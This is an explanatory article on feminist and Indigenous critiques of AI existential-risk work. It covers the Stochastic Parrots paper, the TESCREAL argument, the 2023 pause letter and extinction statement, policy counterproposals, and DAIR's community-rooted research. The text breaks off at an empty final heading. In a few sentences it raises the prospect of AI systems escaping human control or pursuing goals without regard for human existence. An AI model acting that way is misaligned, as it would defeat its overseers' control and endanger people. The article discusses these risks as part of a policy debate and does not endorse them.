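# Research and governance agendas of feminist and Indigenous critics of AI existential-risk work

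## Who the critics are and what they object to

Since about 2020, several feminist and Indigenous scholars have disputed the idea that the main danger of artificial intelligence (AI) is that it might cause human extinction. They work in computer science, linguistics, bioethics, philosophy and Black studies, and some work in community organisations. They do not form a single school of thought, but most start with the harm AI systems already do to identifiable people, and with the companies and states that build and buy those systems. Many have also proposed their own research programmes, data licences, design methods and laws.

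### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term. An engineered virus that killed everyone or an AI system that permanently took control of the world's institutions would count. A war that killed fifty million people would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is the main one. A longtermist donor might fund research on controlling future AI systems rather than malaria nets, because far more people may live in the future than live now. People who aren't longtermists can also fear extinction, for the sake of those alive today.

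Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety claim to protect people from AI. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, defines AI ethics as research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. A typical finding is that a hospital algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. The paper defines AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A typical project tests whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. This definition is deliberately narrow, and other writers also include ordinary malfunctions and wider social effects.

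Intersectional feminism analyses gender together with race, class, colonial history and other structures of power. The standard example from AI is a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. A test that checked only for sex or only for skin colour would have understated the problem.

Coloniality means that the ranking of peoples and knowledge that came with colonial rule survives after that rule ends. An everyday example is software that works well in English and French but hardly at all in most African languages. The theorist Sylvia Wynter, on whom Silva and Oduro rely, argues that Western thought treated one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity itself, and placed Black and Indigenous peoples beneath him.

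### From language models to extinction

The dispute took its present shape around *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked how big is too big for language models, which are programs trained to predict strings of text. The paper does not discuss extinction. BERT, a 2019 Google model, had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Two years later, Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

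Bender and colleagues first objected to the carbon emissions from training large language models. Earlier researchers had estimated that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. Bender and colleagues pointed out that people in the Maldives, much of which the sea may cover by 2100, bear the climate damage, though nobody was building models of that size in their language, Dhivehi.

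They then argued that a very large body of text is not necessarily varied. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under thirty. Cleaning the data can make this worse. One large dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, and so lost pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another. Several models of the period again showed an intersectional pattern, with more bias against people marginalised in more than one way than the sum of the separate biases would predict. Because nobody had documented datasets of this size, harms could not be traced back to their source.

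The last step in the argument of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concerns meaning. A language model learns which forms of words go together, but the paper argues that it has no access to what the words are about, and so it stitches together likely sequences "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves and assume that a person stands behind it. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.

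The paper recommended that researchers weigh environmental and financial costs before they start, collect only as much data as they can afford to document, and consider how a project might fail. It also recommended involving the people a project could hurt while the design can still change. Its claim that language models understand nothing was about the models of 2021, which were trained on text alone, and later systems have cast more doubt on that claim than on anything else in the paper. The other arguments don't depend on it, because a model that understood every word could still have learned from a corpus that nobody had examined.

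Gebru's job co-leading Google's Ethical AI team ended in December 2020, three months before the paper appeared. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), Google wanted the authors to retract the paper, Gebru wrote to ask for answers, and the company fired her and called it a resignation. Her team coined the word "resignated" to describe this. That account takes her side throughout, but Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022), an article on a lecture she gave, also calls it a firing. In the lecture, Gebru said that talk about fair AI achieves nothing where employers do not let the work happen. By then she had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and in March 2023 she and her co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

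Her next argument was about where the ambition to build such systems comes from. With the philosopher Émile P. Torres she published a paper in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for these movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to carry people past their biological limits by technology
- extropianism, an early and optimistic branch of transhumanism
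- singularitarianism, the expectation of runaway growth in machine intelligence
- cosmism, in its modern form a hope of spreading minds through space
- Rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism, which asks how to do the most good
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres ask why companies came to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across most tasks. According to the summary on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, they argue that the values behind this goal descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, along with its racism, ableism, classism and sexism. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the British Eugenics Society with transhumanism, according to a digest of the paper by Globaia, a non-profit. Eugenicists also ranked people by measured intelligence and, as Silva and Oduro retell the argument,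 the newer movements kept the ranking and put a superintelligent machine at the top. On this account, the promise of paradise comes with a fear of apocalypse, because a technology strong enough to remake the world could also destroy it. That fear has become a reason to build AGI first and has not stopped anybody from building it.

Gebru and Torres's paper also makes an engineering argument, which has had less attention than its genealogy. Jaiswal's research summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), reports that the paper calls for "well-scoped" systems. Engineers can test a bridge or a speech transcription program against a specification, but nobody can write a specification for a system that should do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore call the attempt to build such a system inherently unsafe. Gebru said at Stanford that she was "totally against" the push for generality in machine learning.

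Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, objects that Gebru and Torres's genealogy treats quite different philosophies as a single movement, and that Torres takes thought experiments out of context and reads them as plans. The groups in the genealogy do disagree, since many effective altruists spend their money on the poorest people now alive and have no interest in engineering better humans. The philosopher Seth Lazar adds that the genealogy leaves out the many strands in the history of AI that do not fit it.

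The argument from eugenicist origins also has a logical problem. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists, and they built much of modern statistics, which critics of biased algorithms use every day. A method isn't false because eugenicists developed it, and the origins of an idea don't determine how likely an AI catastrophe is. Gebru and Torres can answer that they also allege that the old attitudes still shape what companies build. That claim needs present-day evidence, and the genealogy can at most suggest where to look for it. The case for well-scoped systems would hold even if the genealogy were wrong.

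### What the critics object to

The most common complaint is that speculative harms push documented ones aside. The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, put it as a question: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Silva and Oduro quote two prominent people who have reasoned this way. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. The complaint is strongest as an objection to the method of ranking harms by size, because the loss of everything will always rank above a harm with victims and court records,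 however thin the evidence that such a loss could happen.

There is some data on whether this displacement has happened. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%) and overtook ethics papers in the final year. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and kept a share of between 5% and 7%, though their share fell to 4.2% at the technical conferences alone. Little of the new safety work was about existential risk. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training made up 72% of it, while control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk accounted for 28 papers out of 2,182.

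The critics are mostly concerned with money and legislators' time, which conference papers do not measure, so this evidence does not fully answer their objection.

 Jecker and colleagues do say that talk of catastrophe steers investors towards philosophers of future risk, but they give no figures.

Critics also object that talk of powerful minds hides the responsibility of companies. A sentence such as "AI may escape our control" mentions no employer, supplier or customer. In her Stanford lecture, Gebru instead described about 200 people in an office building outside Nairobi who screened violent posts for Meta through a subcontractor. Some earned as little as $1.50 an hour, and many suffered mental trauma. On the commercial side, the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. On this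 view, forecasts of godlike machines serve as advertising even when they sound like warnings, and the word "safety" lets a firm present itself as humanity's guardian while it avoids questions about wages, data and discrimination.

The objection applies more to some of the rhetoric about existential risk than to the policy. People who fear catastrophe often want binding limits on the same companies. The leading developers have also published frameworks that commit them to safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities, though the critics reply that the companies wrote those frameworks themselves.

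Critics also object that a narrow group decides what counts as a risk. Silva and Oduro describe AI safety as a close community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and overlapping funders. The developers' frameworks share a focus on weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control, but most contain no trigger for racial harm. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are partial exceptions. A company may therefore have to act when its model could help a chemist make a nerve agent, but not when it puts Black applicants for housing at a disadvantage.

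Research is divided in the same way. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in the abstract, and none names a Black community. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because the definitions class most work on social bias as ethics. So they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers focused on race, whatever their label, and found that three described the harm as a safety issue. The clearest examples of this division are studies of toxicity filters and alignment training, which are themselves safety measures. Researchers showed that some of these measures harm speakers of African American English, but published their results as ethics.

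A defender of the frameworks could fairly argue for a division of labour, on the grounds that laws and courts already address discrimination while nothing else prevents the release of a dangerous model. But this does not explain why safety researchers should overlook the damage that their own tools do.

### Reject, rank low, or work on something else

Not all these authors deny existential risk. Gebru and Torres come closest to rejecting the claims outright. Gebru has compared the quarrel between people who want to speed up AI and people who fear doom to a secular religion that sells both utopia and apocalypse. She and Torres reject the story of a coming superintelligence and the authority it gives the people who tell it, but they do not think attempts to build AGI are safe.

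Jecker and colleagues give existential risk low priority but don't try to refute it. They accept that the trillions of people who may live in the future also count. They object to an ethics that sets priorities by adding up numbers, and they would start with the concentrated power of technology companies, decent lives for people now alive, and "feminist insights about the ways AI oppresses people". Someone with this view could accept a good deal of research on catastrophe, as long as it wasn't the first priority.

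Silva and Oduro are harder to place. Silva did the work on a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, an organisation whose name joins the two fields, and their paper takes the idea of catastrophe seriously. They argue that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic, judged by slavery and colonialism, and are surprised by how few safety papers study the catastrophic risks that the field invokes. They want to widen the category of catastrophe, but they stop well short of agreeing with Hinton about which threat is worse. None of the feminist or Indigenous scholars discussed so far puts extinction by AI first.

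Many Indigenous programmes belong to neither camp, because their work has other aims. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, builds speech tools to revive the Māori language and runs them on its own small computing cluster. In *Timnit Gebru*, a 2026 Scientific American interview, Gebru said that Te Hiku constantly inspires her and that DAIR has tried to adopt some of its practices. Her admiration does not make Te Hiku a party to her dispute with the longtermists. Reviving Māori is a reason to build speech tools whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

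## The replies to the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

In March and May 2023, two non-profit organisations published short warnings about highly capable AI systems, signed by well-known scientists and executives. Several of the critics replied within days. Both sides wanted new rules for the same technology at the same time, so their demands are easy to compare.

### What the two texts asked for

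The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called for every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing systems could continue.

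It is hard to measure whether an AI system is "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power. A regulator could then stop every run above a fixed threshold. The institute saw it as an advantage that only a handful of companies could afford such runs, since the pause would not affect anyone else.

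The letter also lists lasting measures: new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarking, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), more than 30,000 by September.

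The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its signatories called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war, but they asked for no law, agency or limit. The center wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. The statement's brevity helped because both supporters of a moratorium and people who wanted to build the same systems under government supervision could sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

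### The reply of 31 March 2023

The first footnote of the pause letter cites "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. The paper is about harm from programs that, in its account, understand nothing. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell rejected the premise their work was cited to support, and replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (DAIR, 2023).

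They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They said that companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few people. They also said that synthetic media reproduce old forms of oppression and make reliable information harder to find, and that power is concentrating in a few hands while inequality grows. The objection is right about workers and data. The letter mentions labour only as jobs that machines might take over, and it does not mention the people who filter a model's outputs or whose pictures were used to train it. The objection is less fair about synthetic media and concentrated power, because the signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with "propaganda and untruth" and insisted that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

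Gebru and her co-authors objected just as much to the letter's vocabulary. As in "Stochastic Parrots", they warned that people trust text too readily when they imagine a mind behind it, and thought phrases such as "powerful digital minds" encourage this. They wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

They asked for these rules:

- People should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media.
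- Organisations that build these systems should document and disclose their training data and model architectures.
- Builders should carry the burden of making safe tools and should answer for what their products put out.
- Regulators should prevent exploitative labour practices.

Disclosure is the most specific of these demands, and several of the others depend on it. An illustrator who suspects that a company trained an image generator on her drawings has a weak case while the company keeps its dataset secret. The demand about labour is the least developed. It appears in the summary at the top of the statement, but the text below describes workers' suffering without proposing wage standards, contract rules or inspections.

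Gebru and her co-authors quoted with approval the pause letter's statement that decisions about AI should not be left to unelected tech leaders. They added that academics enjoying an "AI summer" should not decide either, because most of them depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for the people AI systems affect most: immigrants who face automated border controls, women forced by the authorities to wear particular clothes, workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs, artists and gig workers. They did not describe how these people would get a say, though a seat on a regulator's board, a veto over a particular system and a public consultation would give them very different amounts of power.

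The statement contains no direct argument against a six-month pause. It comes closest when the four refuse to accept the race between companies as a fixed path "where our only choice is how fast to run". A pause would change the speed of that race, but after six months the same firms would own the same data and would still choose what to build based on what is profitable. The four wanted machines that work for people, and they rejected the letter's call to give society time to "adapt".

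They also picked out a footnote that lists eugenics, along with human cloning, among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society has halted. The signatories meant the list as an encouraging precedent. Critics who trace the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics found the word "potentially" revealing, because eugenics did enormous harm and, in their view, has never stopped.

The weakest part of the reply is its claim that powerful systems are "imaginary", which needs an argument now that systems are far more capable than they were in March 2023. The demands for disclosure, labelling and liability do not depend on this claim, since they make at least as much sense for a powerful system as for a weak one.

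### Counterproposals from AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI, has worked closely with DAIR on policy, though it is not a specifically feminist organisation. Sarah Myers West, then its managing director, objected that the pause letter left out the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft, the threat to creative workers and companies' exaggerated claims about their products. She argued that the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

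Two weeks after the reply, she and her colleague Amba Kak led a policy brief with Alex Hanna and Gebru of DAIR and three other researchers. More than fifty organisations and individuals joined them, according to the AI Now Institute. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023) urged the European Union not to exempt general-purpose systems from the AI Act, which it was then negotiating. Its central demand, quoted in Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), was that rules apply to a model's original development as well as to the applications that other firms build on it, and that developers answer for their data and design choices. This would regulate models before anyone had decided what they were for, although the people who made the demand are often described as caring only about applications.

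The fullest alternative was the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework*, published in August 2023 by AI Now, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington, and Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The framework begins with existing laws. US agencies could immediately use civil rights, consumer and competition law against AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission had already forced firms to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data.

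The three groups then ask for prohibitions simple enough to enforce. They would ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, face recognition in public places, and fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. They would also bar the dominant cloud providers from owning large commercial AI businesses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out most of the computing power that their competitors need, and the groups compare them to a railway company that also sells the goods it carries. The United States has broken up such combinations before.

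Their last principle is that companies should have to prove their systems harmless before release. They model this on drug approval, which requires animal tests and three phases of clinical trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients. The groups do not insist on a new agency to approve AI systems in this way, but they want regulators to be able to demand further tests or changes, and they want a public version of each system's documentation in a federal database.

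The framework does not dismiss the risk of extinction. Its three publishers point out that industry leaders warn of it in public while lobbying in private against real accountability, and they conclude that nobody should trust such companies. Legislators who believe the warning have more reason to make companies prove that their products are safe, and those who think the executives exaggerate still have to deal with the discrimination and fraud.

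The Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, includes no item on either 2023 text in its published list of campaigns. The list does include requests to suspend the government's use of face recognition, keep biometric surveillance out of New York schools and let passengers decline face scans at airports. In 2024 the group added a campaign demanding consent, compensation, control and credit for writers whose work companies use to train generative AI.

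In Strickland's interview *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini said the "x-risk" that concerns her is the risk of being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She included slow deaths from automated decisions that keep people from health care or housing. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, she says she does not oppose preventing fatal AI systems, and she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. She suggests that companies that say they fear for humanity could show it by not releasing the tools they are afraid of, which would be a stricter measure than a six-month pause.

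### The demands side by side

The letter is a poor guide to what its organisers wanted from governments, because it had to fit on two pages. Three weeks later, the organisers set out seven recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). A dash in the table means that the documents discussed above contain no such demand.

| Demand | Future of Life Institute (letter, FAQs and April paper) | Reply of 31 March (DAIR) | Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC | Algorithmic Justice League and Buolamwini |
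|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Six-month pause above GPT-4; risk assessment before a developer gets large amounts of computing power | — | No pause; proof of legal compliance at every stage of development | — |
| Checks before release | Audit and certification by accredited outsiders | Companies responsible for safe tools | Companies prove their systems harmless | Companies hold back tools they think could end humanity |
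| Synthetic media | Provenance standards; notice when a user is dealing with a chatbot | Clear labelling | Provenance standards; notice to users | — |
| Training data | — | Public disclosure of data and architectures | Public documentation; strict limits on personal data | Consent, compensation, control and credit for writers |
| Liability | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI | Builders accountable for outputs | No immunity for generative AI under the law that protects online platforms | — |
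| Workers | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | End to exploitative labour practices | Ban on fully automated hiring, firing and management | Rights for writers, as above |
| Corporate power | — | Named as a harm, without a specific remedy | Separation of cloud and AI businesses; competition law | — |
| Banned uses | Arms control for autonomous weapons | — | Predictive policing, emotion recognition, public face recognition and others | Face recognition by government and in schools; autonomous weapons |
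| Public money | Technical safety research | — | — | — |

Gebru and her co-authors agreed with the letter's call for "provenance and watermarking systems" to identify synthetic content, and noted that they had made similar proposals in 2021. The letter also proposes using watermarks to trace stolen models, a purpose their reply does not address. The Future of Life Institute's April paper gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which someone leaked in March 2023 and which anybody could then copy. A hidden mark in the model's parameters might have helped Meta identify the leaker. This use of watermarks protects the company's property as well as the public.

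The two sides agree on liability more than their tone suggests. Strict liability means that an injured person does not have to prove the developer was careless. This goes further than the reply, which calls for builders to be accountable but specifies no legal standard. The institute also made proposals that would largely fit in a paper from AI Now. It wanted audits of smaller systems when they affect people's rights, such as a credit-scoring program that discriminates against ethnic groups, and it wanted governments to record incidents such as the arrest of an innocent person after a false face match.

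The disagreement over audits is partial. Zero Trust calls for annual independent audits of systems already in use, but it distrusts any regime that relies mainly on auditing, above all when a company audits itself or pays the auditor. It argues from experience that such schemes favour big firms, which can afford the paperwork, and hinder regulators.

The main disagreement is over the moratorium based on computing power. A threshold covers only the largest training runs, so a program that screens tenants, which may need very little computation, would never reach it, however many Black families it turned away. Myers West made a similar point about the companies' own proposals in an interview that the AI Now Institute reproduces. She said OpenAI asks for rules on AGI or on models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". Supporters of the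 moratorium can answer that documentation and labelling would not stop a laboratory from training a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and that once such a model exists, anyone who steals a copy could use it. The disagreement depends largely on whether training is dangerous in itself or whether the danger comes only from what companies later do with the model. The critics' 2023 documents hardly discuss this question.

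The disagreement rests on two accounts of the danger. In its April paper, the institute describes advanced systems that might pursue goals without regard for human existence, and cites a survey of more than 700 AI experts in which nearly half gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Technical research is an obvious remedy for that problem, and the paper proposes reserving a quarter of any national AI laboratory's resources for it. On the other account, the danger comes from what companies do for profit, and a better-controlled model might make matters worse because it would serve its owner more reliably. The survey can't settle which account is right, since it records what experts believed, not what has happened. Both dangers can also exist together, and companies' haste is a reason to expect both.

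### The charge of distraction

The critics reacted more sharply to the extinction statement than to the letter. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes Bender's comparison with the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, in which the monster always turns out to be a man in a mask. Bender wrote that the executives shout about a monster so that nobody looks at their data theft, energy use and biased products. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. In an earlier Popular Science article, *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres said that longtermists had helped to create the problem they now feared by promoting AGI as a saviour until billionaires funded companies to build it.

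The accusation of self-interest fits some signatories better than others. Sam Altman had a product to sell, while Hinton signed as an emeritus professor and Bengio as a university scientist. Critics reply that academics depend on the industry's money, but they would need evidence that this applies to each of the two men.

The organisers first answered that people can care about both kinds of harm. In FAQs published on the same day as the reply, the Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to labour and environmental harm as problems that deserve work. It also said it had supported the EU AI Act and the Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, likewise asked governments to confront the threat to human existence while they deal with misuse and misinformation.

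Hendrycks also argued that it is not too early to start building institutions, because they take time to build and few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19. The institute makes a similar argument in the FAQs. It admits that it may be wrong to expect AGI soon, but says that the consequences would be so large if it is right that preparation makes sense anyway. The critics dispute this way of ranking harms by size. The comparison with pandemics is stronger because pandemics have a long record, but extinction by AI has no such record.

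The organisers could also point out that their cause received little money. The April paper cites an estimate that about 100 people worldwide worked full time on making AI safe and aligned. Private investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI the year before. The budget of such a small field could hardly have kept money from research on bias.

Most of these answers do not refute Buolamwini's version of the charge. She argues that calling hypothetical harms more important shifts resources and legislative attention towards them. Legislators have limited time, so a committee may hear about only one of the two subjects even if they are compatible in principle. Kak of the AI Now Institute made a different complaint, that letters from industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". An organisation can fund work on bias and still leave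 content moderators and tenants off the list of people whom governments consult, and neither the FAQs nor the press release addresses this complaint.

### Later calls to slow down

No laboratory paused. On the day of the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and thought competition had intensified.

Its next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause and set no condition about public consent. A few months before the 2025 statement, Myers West had defended a similar principle for AI in general, when the AI Now Institute helped to organise a response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. She said the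 central idea of that effort was that people should have a voice in "whether and under what conditions this technology gets used". Her principle covers software already used in warehouses and benefits offices, which the proposed ban would not affect, so her earlier objection to rules with a high threshold still applies.

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its pledge to hold back development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that despite its reputation for safety, the company had always fallen short in preventing harm to people. In the same week Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, said that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write red lines into law. By then the two institutes agreed, at least, that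 self-regulation was inadequate.

Two more calls for restraint followed: the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. Amodei proposed to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry and seek cooperation between countries. Under the Zero Trust framework, the evaluators would be better than a company checking itself, if they had full access and did not depend on the company for their income. People who want competition law to break up the leading firms' power would find coordination among those firms much harder to accept. This is an inference from what AI Now and its partners wrote in 2023, and they may judge the essay differently.

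Autonomous weapons are the only subject on which Buolamwini and the Future of Life Institute have always wanted the same prohibition. On 28 September 2026 the institute reported on a forum in New York it had co-sponsored with six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross, among others. Ministers and UN officials at the forum called on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty in November.

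## DAIR, a research institute built around affected communities

The reply to the pause letter left open how the people most affected by AI systems would get a say. Gebru had already addressed this question for research by launching DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she lost her job at Google. Gig workers and labour organisers now do research there alongside computer scientists.

### Purpose and funding

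Gebru believes that the harms of AI are preventable, and that companies fail to prevent them because profit decides what their researchers study. In DAIR's founding announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she promised a place without that pressure, where researchers around the world would take their questions from their own communities. In *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, a Communications of the ACM interview with her and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, Gebru also criticized computer scientists for the academic habit of treating a published paper as the goal. Hanna wanted to judge a project by whether it improved life for a particular group, such as people who face harassment on social media.

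DAIR's stated aim is to use AI where it helps people, warn of possible harm, and block systems that do more harm than good, so it does not reject AI as such.

DAIR started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), it first operated as a project of another non-profit, Code for Science and Society, and planned to incorporate separately later. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, a 2025 grant gave DAIR $800,000 over 22 months for general running costs, which is about $436,000 a year. These are small sums for AI research. According to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, the Allen Institute, a non-profit that builds open language models, had expenses of $145 million in 2024, which is about 39 times DAIR's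 starting money.

Gebru has wanted other income for DAIR from the beginning. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) reported that DAIR hoped to earn money by consulting on AI ethics, but she later told Communications of the ACM that it had no concrete plans to do so. In a December 2023 letter marking DAIR's second anniversary, she was still looking for ways to diversify its income.

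Most of the early grants were unrestricted, so the foundations did not pick the projects, though they could still decline to renew. Gebru expected DAIR to anger somebody powerful in the non-profit world sooner or later, and said this would put everyone's job at risk, including her own. DAIR had just published a statement on the war in Gaza, which few other technology organisations had done. A foundation has less reason than Google to suppress research on Google, but DAIR has no product income to support it if two or three funders leave at once.

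### Staff in many countries

DAIR does not ask researchers to move. Gebru thinks researchers who have to emigrate for a job add to the brain drain from their countries, and that they do better work in communities they already know. Bloomberg's *Timnit Gebru’s New Research Group Wants to Free AI* reported at the launch that she planned to hire five researchers within a year. By December 2023 the team had grown to 16 people on three continents, according to the newsletter archive that includes DAIR's *Supporting gig workers, AI in the courtroom, and more (March)*.

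Several fellows also have jobs elsewhere. According to DAIR's staff biographies, Asmelash Teka Hadgu is chief technology officer of Lesan, a company that translates Ethiopian languages. Krystal Kauffman leads Turkopticon, which campaigns for people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. Adrienne Williams drove deliveries for Amazon before she studied its wage practices, and Meron Estefanos, a radio journalist, has spent 17 years negotiating the release of kidnapped refugees. They bring knowledge that a university department would need years to acquire, but a very small team, some of it part-time, has to cover subjects as far apart as Tigrinya social media, American campus protests and satellite images.

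### The seven principles

DAIR calls its approach community-rooted research, which means that researchers set the questions, methods and benefits of a study with the people it concerns. It contrasts this with "parachute" research, in which academics drop into a community, collect data and leave with the credit. DAIR's *Towards truly community-centered research*, an illustrated booklet, explains seven principles, and DAIR's *Research philosophy* gives a shorter version. In practice they come to this:

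- **Community:** People who have lived with a technology's harms lead the research on it, so a study begins with their question and not with a gap in the academic literature.
- **Trust and time:** Researchers keep up relationships after a project ends, and put a community's needs before deadlines and publications.
- **Knowledge production:** A union's record of unpaid overtime counts as research, and academics should learn from it and cite it.
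- **Redistribution:** Taking part in a study is work, so researchers pay their collaborators and share credit and opportunities with them.
- **Accountability:** Researchers answer to the people they work with, and publish results in a form those people can use.
- **Interrogating power:** Executives and other decision makers become subjects of study, as well as the people their decisions affect.
- **Imagination:** Researchers set time aside to think about technology that does not exist yet. Gebru admitted in 2023 that they struggled to find that time because there were "too many fires to put out".

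DAIR phrases the principles as questions researchers should ask themselves, such as "Who are we trying to serve?" A collaborator who feels badly treated therefore has no rule to cite. The principles also don't specify who owns the finished work, and ownership arrangements differ across DAIR's projects.

### Satellite images of South African townships

Under apartheid, the South African government forced Black people to live in townships apart from white neighbourhoods, and much of that layout survives. Raesetje Sefala, DAIR's first research fellow, uses satellite images and computer vision (programs that analyse pictures) to study how the segregation has changed. A program needs a large set of labelled images before it can tell a township from a suburb, and one of Sefala's main contributions was a method for building such a dataset. Gebru told Communications of the ACM that work of this kind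 is very difficult to publish in computer science, where new algorithms bring more credit than new data.

A program that recognises South African townships might be useless in Brazil, but Hanna and Gebru don't consider this a defect. They argue that insisting on a method that works everywhere produces one that works well for nobody, and that a good local project can influence others by example. Since February 2024 DAIR has offered the dataset on request, which gives it some idea of who uses the images. This matters because a map of poor neighbourhoods could help a property speculator as easily as a housing campaign. The dataset provides evidence, but it will change where South Africans live only if a campaign or a housing department acts on it.

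### The Data Workers' Inquiry

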